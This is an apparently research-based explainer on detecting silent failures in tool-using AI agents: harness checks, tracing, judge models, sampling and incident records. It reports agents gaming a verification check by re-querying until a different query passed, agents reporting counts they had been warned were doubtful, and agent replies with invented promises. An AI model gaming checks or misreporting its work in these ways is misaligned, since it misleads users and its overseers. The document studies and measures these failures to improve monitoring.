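### Other exact checks and learned rules

The count identity works only for counts, and only if the API supports negation. SilentGuard treats several other checks as exact too.

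| Check | Fault it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every returned record meets the filter, and none repeats | An ignored filter in a list | A record that the API left out |
| The length of a list matches the reported total | A shortened list | A total with the same error |
| Pages of results do not overlap | Faulty paging | A record missing from every page |
| The API's documentation lists every parameter | A misnamed filter | A wrong value, or a filter inside a query string |
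| Changing a filter's value changes the count | An ignored filter | A filter that the agent never sent |

Checking the length of a returned list could catch truncated results, which the monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues was weakest at detecting. Similarly, the system can check a change to data by reading the data back afterwards. Dip and colleagues list both checks but did not test them.

Changing the filter's value caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the probes of public APIs. This check is less certain than the count identity because two values can have the same count by chance, as when two departments might each have 40 employees.

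Dip and colleagues also read the documentation of 84 operations in 13 public APIs. They judged that 61 allowed at least one exact check, including all 43 search and list operations but only five of the 16 that look up a record by its identifier. All 84 had a published list of parameters, and tools with poorer documentation would allow fewer checks.

Where no exact check exists, a program can learn rules from past responses. Panthi and Abdelfattah used this method for the notices in their Outcome Monitors. Their program looks for patterns such as these in responses from runs without faults:

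- A price is always above zero.
- The flight number in the response matches the one in the request.
- A currency field contains only certain values.
- One date never comes after another.

The program found 15,041 such rules in 400 workflows in under two seconds. But a rule that holds in every example can still be false. If all the examples used dollars or euros, the first correct price in yen would raise a false alarm.

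### Release, withhold or warn

SilentGuard's response to a failed check depends on how likely the check is to be wrong. If a learned rule held in n clean examples, SilentGuard estimates its false alarm rate as 1/(n + 2). For exact checks, it sets the rate to zero.

1. If a result passes every check, the harness releases it.
2. If it fails, the harness sends the same call again and releases the new result if that one passes.
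3. If it fails again on a check with an estimated false alarm rate of at most 1%, the harness withholds the value. It tells the agent not to guess, and to try another query or answer that the count cannot be determined.
4. If only less certain checks failed, the harness releases the result with a warning.

A learned rule would need 98 clean examples to reach the 1% limit. No rule in the tests had more than 52, so SilentGuard withheld results after exact checks but only warned after learned ones.

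For counting tasks, the harness also checks the final answer. It accepts a count only if the count passed the earlier checks and came from a query with at least as many conditions as any other in the run. Without the second requirement, an agent could verify the number of tumour samples and report it as the number that passed quality control. After rejecting two answers, the harness itself returns the answer that the count cannot be determined.

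### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues tested this on 36 counting tasks with 400 invented catalogue records. Agents could see the counts but not the records. Seven open-weight models did each task twice under each of six faults, and twice with no fault. Every fault lasted the whole run and returned status 200.

The tests separated three things that might prevent a wrong answer: evidence that the count is wrong, permission to give no count, and enforcement by the harness. To measure the value of evidence, the researchers used one judge model in four settings. These are the shares of faulty runs that ended with a wrong count:

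| | Judge only advises the agent | Harness blocks what the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the request and response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge also sees the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking without evidence had almost no effect because the judge couldn't identify which counts to block. Learned rules had the same problem, flagging 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of runs without a fault. Providing evidence also had almost no effect when the agent could ignore it.

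The next comparison used the count identity directly, without a judge.

| Method | Wrong count | No count given | Correct when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Permission to abstain, no check | 73.3% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Check with a warning | 70.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

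The fall from 70.1% to 1.7% overstates the effect of enforcement, because SilentGuard's messages also include permission not to give a count. A fairer comparison is with the 18.2% for a warning plus permission. The main benefit of enforcement is that results vary less between models. With a warning and permission, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59%, while with SilentGuard no model exceeded 4%.

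The harness also has to hide rejected counts from the agent. In a variant that accepted only verified counts but left the failed count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In 130 of these 266 wrong answers, the agent kept sending new queries until one passed the check, then reported that count even though it answered a different question.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) reports similar evidence from a task that doesn't involve counting, in which agents used computer-aided design software. Agents that had to measure a design before claiming it was finished produced 5 silent failures in 156 attempts, compared with 22 for agents that worked in a single step. Some of that difference may come from the chance to correct a design after measuring it.

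### Why agents reported counts they had been told to doubt

The judge that saw the extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs, but agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those runs. The agents had noticed at least some of the warnings. In tests with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence averaged 1.00 on tasks without a fault and 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

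Dip and colleagues conclude that models give a number unless told that they may abstain. They cite researchers who argue that training and scoring reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The large effect of allowing models to abstain supports this argument, but doesn't explain why some models still gave wrong counts more than half the time.

The tasks probably contributed, because each one ended with an instruction to return a count in a fixed format. An agent that follows this instruction has to give a number, and the suspect one is the only number it has. The strict scoring also counted a wrong number as an error even when the agent added a clear caveat, although a user who reads the caveat might not rely on the number.

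### Frontier models and real APIs

More capable models also reported false counts. Three GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count in 70.2% of faulty runs on average, and SilentGuard cut this to 0.5%.

| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

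Sol was wrong most often without a guard but responded best to a warning. Telling the three models to run the check themselves cut wrong answers to 4.5%, but it also cut the share of fault-free tasks they answered correctly from 92.1% to 20.4%. With SilentGuard, they answered 98.1% of fault-free tasks correctly. The tests ran on an internal platform at the drug company Genentech, whose policy prevents the release of the logs, so outsiders can't examine why the models behaved differently.

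In a test on nine real public APIs with one filter name wrong in the documentation, SilentGuard reduced the open models' wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised their correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Correct answers rose because the agents could recover in this test. The harness rejected the misnamed filter and listed the valid ones, and the agents corrected their calls.

The count identity contributed nothing to this result. Checking parameter names alone left 21.0% of answers wrong. Most of the remaining errors came from four APIs that take filters inside a query string, including the NCBI gene database, where 57% of answers were still wrong. Dip and colleagues later replayed 60 wrong answers from such APIs and found that the identity would have caught eight. In 14 others the agent had dropped a condition, and in 38 it had written a different query that passed the check, such as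 one with plain words instead of a field name.

### What withholding costs

**Extra queries.** With SilentGuard, a faulty run took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as many tokens. The judge that saw the extra queries took 47.2 seconds. Stopping at the first failed test cut the average number of extra queries on faulty results from 5.2 to 2.3. But a correct result has to pass every test, so it still needs an average of 5.2. Most results in a working system are presumably correct, so stopping early saves little in practice. The extra queries are a problem if the API charges for each call or limits the number of calls.

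In the main test, SilentGuard mostly replaced wrong counts with no count, and correct answers under faults fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the lost correct answers involved an API that ignored negation. The API returned the right count, but the harness's extra query then failed.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer is worth one point, no answer is worth nothing and a wrong answer costs λ points:

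score = share correct − λ × share wrong

Under these faults, SilentGuard scores higher than no guard if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good (λ above about 0.2). Faults are rarer in normal use. If a quarter of runs had a fault, an unguarded agent would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong.

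The harness could instead try to repair the count by calculating it another way. On the original faults, this gave 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong answers, so SilentGuard scores higher only if λ exceeds about 44. The researchers then wrote six new faults and ran 216 tasks through the harness without a model.

| Method | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 132 | 84 | 0 |
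| Repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |

Repair marked 49 of its wrong counts as verified. On these faults, SilentGuard scores higher once λ exceeds 0.8.

Simple retries work better than SilentGuard for faults that clear quickly. When a fault affected only the first call to a tool in the ToolMaze benchmark, sending every call twice gave 60.4% task success, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But sending calls twice also repeated an average of 2.36 actions per run, such as bookings and payments.

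**Faults that pass every check.** All 53 of SilentGuard's wrong counts in the table came from faults that kept the identity true. For example, an API might treat "pass" as a prefix and also count samples marked "pass with warning". The negated query leaves those samples out, so the two counts still add up to the total.

The empty results from the people-search API would pass for the same reason. If the server doesn't recognise "engineering", no employees match it and all of them match "not engineering". With 120 employees, the counts are 0 and 120, which add up to the correct total. A check that changing the value changes the count also passes if the server recognises the new value. A list of allowed values in the schema is a better defence here.

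An API that reads outdated data also passes, because every query reads the same data. Detecting this requires an independent source.

### When a warning is enough

Outcome Monitors only warn, yet they more than doubled task completion on ToolMaze. Warnings had poor results in the counting tests, where the only source of the count was broken and a warned agent could only report the suspect number or give none. ToolMaze usually offers another tool that can do the same job. After 484 notices, agents switched to a listed alternative 48.6% of the time and retried the same tool 14.0% of the time.

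Notices also help only if the fault would otherwise keep the model from completing the task. In a simulated shop, Panthi and Abdelfattah gave some orders a status that doesn't exist. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without notices and 20 with them. When they instead made the payment differ from the total price of the items, the model completed 35 of 50 with or without notices.

On ToolMaze's own faults, the learned rules detected 79.6% of faulty results and raised false alarms on 1.39% of clean ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah then had someone who hadn't seen the rules write new faults based on incidents Wu documented, and detection fell to about 46%. For one of the two models tested, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. They caught none of the shortened results and only three in ten error pages delivered as content, the kind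 of fault behind the false "platform crisis".

The notices added $0.13 to the cost of a batch of 160 runs, while a second model that reviewed each call added $9.24 and helped less. But the notices can do harm. In 114 pairs of runs without a fault, false alarms coincided with five extra completed tasks and five extra failures. On the most pessimistic reading of the data, notices would help overall only if at least about a third of runs had a fault.

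### Conditions written for each tool

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches two conditions to every tool. A precondition must hold before the call, for example that the agent knows the user's location. A postcondition must hold for the result, for example that it contains a numeric temperature. If a result fails its postcondition, the harness discards it and tries another suitable tool.

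On a benchmark of real tool servers, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls, 17.6% before they ran and 11.8% afterwards. The later rejections included calls that returned an empty result with a success code, which made up 6.3% of all calls. Checking results helped task completion more than checking preconditions before a call ran. GPT-5.2's average success rate fell from 57.0% to 46.2% without the result checks, compared with 52.5% without the preconditions.

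The 29.4% does not measure how many rejected results were wrong. A rule against empty results would catch the failed people searches, but it would also reject a correct answer of "none". In one example from the paper, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, which answers the question, but ToolGate rejects the result because the postcondition also requires humidity. A second tool supplies the humidity. Without another tool, the user would get no answer.

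These conditions also have the limitation that the count identity was meant to overcome. A postcondition that requires a whole number accepts both 120 and 30 as the number of tumour samples, even if only one of them is correct.

### A verifier that knows the right answer

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) reports the best result for a run-time check. Its harness classifies each failure and chooses a remedy, such as a retry, a fresh search or a different tool, within a fixed budget. A verifier then checks the outcome, and the harness tries again if the verifier rejects it. When tools returned plausible but wrong values, five set-ups without a verifier failed silently in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs, compared with 0.0% with the verifier. Adding the verifier raised the average number of tool, model and verifier calls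 per task from 1.74 to 3.12.

This figure may not transfer to live systems. The verifier used the success criteria written for each task, and Babu and Agrawal created wrong outputs by breaking those same criteria. The verifier therefore had a definition of the correct result for each request, which a live system usually lacks. Babu and Agrawal also wrote the 100 tasks and the fault templates themselves and used simulated tools. They warn against reading the zero as a general guarantee.

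Another small test used a live model to choose the tools and write the answers. The harness detected a failure in 14 of 30 runs with the verifier and 6 of 30 without it. All 30 runs succeeded with the verifier and 29 succeeded without it, a difference too small to show how well the verifier would work outside the simulation.

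## Recording and scoring live traffic

Run-time checks catch only the faults they were written to detect. To find the rest, a team has to search finished requests, and it can search only what it recorded. Suppose the shop discovers in June that its assistant has been quoting the old return policy since March. To find the customers who were misinformed, the shop needs a record of which copy of the policy the model read in each conversation and what happened to each refund.

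### What a trace has to contain

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a trace into spans, each recording one operation, such as a model call. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for these spans and gives each a requirement level. Every span must include the name of its operation and, if the operation failed, the type of error. Token counts and the name of the model that answered are "recommended". Tool arguments, tool results, messages and retrieved documents are "opt-in", so they stay out of the trace unless a developer turns them on.

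| What an investigator needs | In the refund case | Field in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arguments | The order number and $80 | Opt-in |
| Full tool results | The customer's record, "accepted" | Opt-in |
| Retrieved documents | The return policy | Opt-in |
| Document version | The copy from before March | None |
| Model version | The model that wrote the reply | Recommended |
| Version of the instructions | The shop's rules for the assistant that day | Prompt name and agent version |
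| The user's authority | A customer, with access to their own orders | None |
| Final effect | The payment system rejected the refund | None |

With the default settings, the trace of the refund request would show seven calls with their durations and token counts, and no errors, even if the agent had refunded $800 on somebody else's order.

The opt-in fields help only partly. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which lists these fields, requires only an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document. With these, the shop could find every reply that drew on the return policy, but not which version of the policy the model read. Teams can add their own fields for the document's version and the user's permissions. A refund may go through after the trace has ended, so the trace should include the refund's reference number to let the team check the ledger later.

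The OpenTelemetry conventions leave content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the trace.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing. Their official status is "Development", and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The project has already renamed the field "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". After an upgrade, a dashboard that still filters on the old name will silently return no matching records.

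### Signals computed from traces

Nobody can read every trace, so teams compute numbers from them and look for changes.

| Signal | A fault that could change it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Results per search | A tool starts to ignore a filter | The database has grown |
| Share of searches with no results | A vendor renames its labels | Users ask about rarer things |
| Identical repeated calls | The agent is stuck | The agent is waiting for a payment to clear |
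| Share of calls to each tool | The agent stops looking up the policy | A new product brings different questions |
| Corrections by users | Answers have become less accurate | Users change their minds more often |
| Cost per task | Loops, or a context that keeps growing | Users send longer documents |

A practitioner's post published by CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, recommends cost as the main signal to monitor. It advises sending an alert when a session costs several times the agent's recent average, and blocking identical consecutive calls outright. A program then flags sessions with loops, high costs or tool errors, and people review only those. The post gives no detection rates. The refund request would pass all of these checks because it cost the usual amount and repeated no calls.

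User corrections are valuable because they come from outside the system. In the assistant that Wu studied, people who looked at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. But corrections can arrive late, as when a customer waits a week before checking a bank balance.

To decide whether a signal has really changed, a team can compare two periods with a standard statistical test. For a share such as the empty-result rate, the test divides the change by the variation that chance would produce:

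z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two periods, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of searches, and p is the rate for both periods combined. If 4% of 2,000 searches came back empty last week and 6% of 2,000 did this week, z is 2.9. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.4% of the time. A chi-squared test can check for a change in the mix of tools.

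A team that runs drift tests on 50 signals a day at the usual 5% threshold should expect two or three false alarms a day. With two million searches a week, even a rise in a rate from 4.00% to 4.05% is statistically significant, so an alert also needs a minimum size of change. Drift tests also miss failures that have been present from the start, such as an API that has always ignored a filter, because the numbers stay steady.

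### Anomaly detection

A program can learn what normal traces look like instead of watching one signal at a time. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes each trace with 16 features, including the number of steps, the tools used, token counts and latency. Of the several methods tested, the best was a classifier trained on labelled examples, which was 98% accurate on a stock market assistant and 95% on a writing assistant. A method that needs only normal traces for training reached 96% and 90%.

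These figures are weak evidence about silent failures because of how the team labelled the traces. A trace counted as anomalous if it contained a recorded error, if the agent used any agent or tool more than once, or if it left the path that an expert expected. Recorded errors are not silent, and a classifier that counts tool calls can easily learn the rule about repeated use. The paper lists wrong tool results and answers with missing details as silent failures, but the labels don't cover them. The refund request followed the expected path, so it would have counted as normal.

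The classifier missed 13 of 438 anomalies on the stock market assistant. These tended to be short runs that took a wrong path without a loop or an error, which Pathak and colleagues call strong examples of silent failures. On the writing assistant, it falsely flagged six of 49 normal runs, judging by the published figures. More than 60% of the traces in each dataset were anomalous, so in a live system with few faults, a much larger share of the alarms would be false.

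*TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls recorded at a gateway, so it suits companies that can't see an agent's prompts or reasoning.

Checking only for error messages misses many failures. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built rules that mark a step as a warning or an error based on its output. The rules found a problem in 56.8% of failed runs on a set of general tasks and 31.0% of those on a set of retail conversations. In one retail run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose and keep the rest of an order. The agent said this was possible, then cancelled the whole order. The tool returned no error because it had done what the call requested.

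### What a judge model sees

With a judge model added, the same system found a problem in 95% to 100% of the failed general runs and 72% to 90% of the failed retail runs, depending on the judge. It caught the cancelled order. But the test included only failed runs, so a judge that flagged every run would have scored 100%.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoided this problem by pairing each faulty run with a correct one. The test used a simulated support desk with 100 correct runs and 300 copies that each contained one planted fault, such as issuing a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters judged the runs in two ways.

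| Runs | Flagged when the judge saw only the request and reply | Flagged when the judge checked every step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33% | 0% |
| Fault that leaves the reply unchanged | 34–76%, depending on the fault | 100% |
| Agent stops early | 100% | 96% |
| Invented promise added to the reply | 50% | 18% |

The judge's apparent detection rate of 34–76% does not show that it can detect these faults. When a fault leaves the reply unchanged, the judge reads the same text as for the correct run, and it gave the same verdict both times. It appeared to succeed because it flagged many runs of this kind, including correct ones. A team that tests a judge only on failures would not notice this.

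The judge was shown every step of each run but often failed to check the reply against those steps. One reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the trace contained no subscription. The judge marked every step correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught an invented voucher in all eight attempts, but it caught the other three invented promises only once in 42 attempts.

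The judge's performance depends on its instructions as well as the evidence it sees. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points for faults that left the reply unchanged. A majority vote of three judgements tripled the time without a measurable benefit, because the judge usually made the same mistake each time. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

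Planted faults also seem easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi used the Qwen model as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule-based checker flagged 13 of them. The step-by-step judge flagged six of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in a similar test. Both judges are small, older models, so the exact rates probably don't apply to the best models of late 2026.

### Agreement with people

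A judge can also locate the failures it detects. Phan and colleagues report that, for failures in runs that GPT-5-mini flagged, the model chose a location within three steps of the one human annotators chose 83% of the time on the general tasks and 82% on the retail tasks.

Agreement between annotators and the judge depends on both having the same evidence. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave its three expert annotators the same information as the judge, including a list of changes to the database. That makes the comparison fair, but it measures whether they reach the same verdict, not whether the verdict is correct. A person who read only the refund trace would probably approve it too.

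Judges have some weaknesses that are specific to scoring agents. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer runs and a failure to notice tool calls that have wrong arguments or name tools that don't exist. Advani found another, which is that confident claims of success mislead judges.

A judge can also detect a problem that is never reported to anyone. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied software-generated conversations with an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, but the automated quality gate reported none. In an earlier batch, the gate had caught two of nine recurring problems.

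The "one in five" in the title is mostly due to how the company had connected its judge, not to the judge model itself. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Most of these notes described mishandled order confirmations or wrong shopping carts, but the scoring form only had categories for intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of 114 such notes under brand voice. The gate didn't use any of the three scores, because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules.

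Zhang and colleagues argue that problems spread over several turns are harder for a judge that scores one reply at a time. In one conversation, a customer asked for the total, then asked two questions about caffeine, then said "just confirm my order". A reviewer has to remember a proposal from three turns earlier to see whether the agent confirmed the right order. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the judge how the cart changed between turns, but they have not tested this.

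People miss defects too. Two annotators independently read 80 of the conversations. At least one of them flagged a defect in 16, but both flagged only eight of those. They agreed on 90% of the 80 conversations mostly because neither flagged a defect in the other 64.

### Why most flags are wrong when faults are rare

In the counting tests by Dip and colleagues, the judge that was given the results of extra queries flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of runs without a fault. If a live system handled 10,000 runs and 1% were faulty, a judge with these rates would flag about 82 of the 100 faulty runs and about 1,376 of the 9,900 correct ones. Fewer than 6% of those 1,458 flags would be right.

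| True fault rate | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,120 | 695 | 86% |
| 10% | 824 | 1,251 | 40% |
| 1% | 82 | 1,376 | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,389 | 0.6% |

At a 1% fault rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half the flags to be right. Few published tests are large enough to show that a judge's false alarm rate is that low. The step-by-step judge in the support desk test raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at a 5% fault rate, between 55% and 100% of this judge's flags could be right. For the judge that saw only the reply, the share would be about 9%.

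### Estimating the true fault rate

The share of runs that a judge flags is a poor estimate of the share that are faulty. In the example above, the judge flags 14.6% of runs, but only 1% are faulty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the flagged share is too high when few runs are faulty and too low when many are. For this judge, false alarms and missed faults cancel out only when about 44% of runs are faulty.

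A correction from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of faulty runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of correct runs that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the formula for judge models:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

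With the numbers above, this gives (0.1458 + 0.861 − 1) / (0.824 + 0.861 − 1), which is about 0.01, or 1%.

When faults are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can greatly change the estimated fault rate. If the real false alarm rate were 12.9% instead of 13.9%, the same flags would give an estimated fault rate of 2.4%, and if it were 14.9%, the estimate would fall below zero. Measuring the false alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 4,600 human-labelled correct runs. If a team can label that many random runs, it is better to count the faulty ones directly, which would measure a 1% fault rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

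The judge's error rates can also shift without warning. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and evidence, but on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged 23 of the 100 correct runs instead of 33. A change of that size would make the corrected estimate useless until someone measured the rates again.

The formula can't help if the judge flags nothing. For the batch in which the ordering agent's gate reported no failures, the formula gives a fault rate of zero or less, although people had confirmed 23 defects.

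### How many runs people need to review

The alternative is for people to review a random sample. The formula for catching a leak with n probes applies here too, where p is now the fault rate and n the number of runs reviewed. Setting 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ to 95% and solving for n gives roughly:

n ≈ 3 / p

| Fault rate | Runs to review | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
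| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |

By the same rule, if reviewers find no faults in 300 random runs, the team can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%.

Both uses assume that reviewers catch every fault and that the runs are independent. If reviewers catch only half of the faults, twice as many runs are needed. 300 runs in which the same customer asks the same question provide much less evidence than 300 independent runs. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that raised no false alarms in 207 ordinary runs. Treating those runs as independent gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the false alarm rate. Allowing for related runs raises the limit to 4.0% or about 11%, depending on how the runs are grouped.

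Random review is a poor way to find rare safety failures. Suppose that one request in 100,000 exposes another tenant's data. A system that handles 10,000 requests a day will then leak data about once every ten days. If people review 5% of requests, they will come across a leak about once every 200 days, and they may not recognise it. An automatic check can cover every request by comparing each document's permitted readers with the recipients of the answer.

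### Sampling the risky runs more heavily

Reviewers find more faults if they concentrate on runs likely to contain them, such as those with large refunds or searches that return no results. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 runs are risky and 73 of those are faulty, and 27 of the other 9,000 are faulty too. Reviewers have time to check 500 runs.

- A random sample of 500 contains five faults on average, a rate of 1%.
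- A sample of 400 risky runs and 100 others contains about 29 faults, a rate of almost 6%.

The second sample is much better for finding faults to fix, but its 6% fault rate is nearly six times the true rate. The team can correct this by counting each risky run in the sample as 2.5 runs and each ordinary run as 90. On average this gives the right total of 100 faults, but a single sample can be far off. About three-quarters of the time, the 100 ordinary runs contain no fault and the estimate is around 73. One fault among them raises it to around 163.

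Risk-based sampling also tends to miss failures that its definition of risk doesn't cover. An $80 refund with a normal cost and no errors would count as ordinary, so reviewers would rarely see it. A team that wants to discover new kinds of failure has to keep part of its sample random.

A rule that chooses runs by their outcome, such as "keep every search with no results", also works only if the harness holds the full record until the request has finished. OpenTelemetry lists the fields a program can use at the start of an operation to decide whether to keep a record: the type of operation, the provider, the model and the server's address. None of these shows how the operation will end.

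### What it costs to score everything

Running a judge on every request is now cheap. Phan and colleagues spent $0.42 judging all 73 failed runs with GPT-5-mini and $0.11 with DeepSeek-v4-flash, or about $57 and $15 per 10,000 runs. An earlier method that makes several model calls per run cost $2.46 on the same runs. The researchers work at Huawei, where their system can score all the hundreds of daily runs of an agent that investigates cloud incidents. Nobody has labelled those runs, so the system's detection rate on them is unknown.

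The saving comes from making only one model call per run and giving the judge a shorter trace. The program compresses tool results and removes repeated text. If the trace is still longer than 50,000 characters, the program shortens the outputs of individual steps, starting with those that show no warning or error. This order is sensible for investigating failures that produce warnings or errors, but it can cut the evidence of a silent failure, which is usually in a step that looks normal.

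Human review costs far more than running the judge. At two minutes per flag, reviewing the 1,458 flags in the earlier example would take about 49 hours, almost all of it spent on correct runs. A team can reduce this time by having a program check each flag first, for instance by looking up the refund in the ledger.

**Delay** is a problem only for some agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a survey and interviews from April to November 2025, found that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. The judge in the Huawei test took 24 seconds per run on average, so it could finish before many of these agents deliver their results. In a live chat, it would have to run after the customer had read the false promise.

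**Privacy** is a greater obstacle, because a judge needs the text that the OpenTelemetry conventions leave out by default. Phan and colleagues report that small models running on the company's own servers were good enough for their deployment, and this setup keeps the traces in-house. The company could also delete the text after scoring and keep only the result. The conventions have fields for a score, a label and an explanation, but the explanation may repeat confidential details from the deleted text.

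Most teams surveyed by Pan and colleagues had not automated this work. Of the 86 deployed agents in the survey, 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their output, with judge models as a supplement. Three-quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with real users. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks and events, and practice may have changed in the year since. In the survey, 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, which gave people a regular chance to notice mistakes, but that check is lost when agents run for longer without supervision.

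## How long silent failures last and how to test a monitor

When a monitor raises no alarms, the system may be healthy or the monitor may be missing a failure. A team can find out which by looking at how long earlier failures went unnoticed and by testing the monitor.

### Eight weeks of one assistant

The most detailed record comes from the personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The study covers 9 April to 2 June 2026 and includes every incident that reached live use, continued for some time while all automatic indicators looked normal, and ended with a full written analysis. Wu sorted the 22 incidents by how the error escaped notice.

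| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaved unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool stopped on malformed characters, which also stopped the monitoring script | 7 days |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places, then ran without its filter | 5 days |
| The error, or its cause, got lost | 5 | An alert said "502: Bad Gateway" but not that a quota had run out | 2 days |
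| A model or script produced plausible text from bad input | 4 | A weekly review consisted of leftover headings | Weeks |
| Somebody skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool misled them | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed | 60 days |

Wu reports silent failures that lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and saved a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename its software reserved. If that file contained any text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed code word unless something needed attention. Another program removed the code word before delivery, so the user's messages got no reply, although every component worked as designed.

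Finding these failures took 10 to 100 times as long as fixing them. The ones that lasted longest had simple causes in places where no test ran, such as the operating system's permissions.

By the end of the study, the assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which compare the system's files and settings with written rules. The tests and checks kept passing during most of the incidents. A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures and made remarks such as "this digest looks shallow" or "didn't receive yesterday's analysis".

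The comparison between people and tests is partly circular, because a fault that a test caught never became a silent incident. Wu acknowledges this, and also that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Wu and an AI model, Claude, run the system together and classified the incidents without an independent check. The durations come from this one system, which had been running only since early March, so no failure could have lasted much more than three months by June. Failures that were still silent then are missing from the data, so the true longest silence is unknown.

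### Four days compared with twelve minutes

Paul and Nandy studied 150 incidents, 51% of which were silent failures. People took a mean of 4.2 days to detect silent failures and 12 minutes to detect crashes, a ratio of about 500.

The direction of this result is believable, but the exact figures are hard to check. Of the 150 incidents, 97 come from public reports on open-source projects. The other 53 are anonymised reports from a small number of companies, so outsiders can't examine them. Paul and Nandy also give no median or range, and a few failures that lasted weeks could account for much of the 4.2-day mean.

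At least one of the causes they describe is doubtful. They write that passing data between a Python program and a TypeScript program changed a threshold from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, which then failed a test for exact equality and removed 23% of results. Both languages normally store such numbers in double precision, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 0.0000000000000001 apart. The two thresholds differ by a tenth of that, so both languages store them as the same number and the equality test would pass. The incident may have had another cause, but the documented one can't be right as written. Their account of an index whose vectors changed length has a similar problem.

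### What AI companies' own evaluations missed

Companies that build the models also learn about silent failures from users. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes three bugs in its servers. The earliest began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Users complained early that month, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. A routine change on 29 August sent many more requests to the wrong servers.

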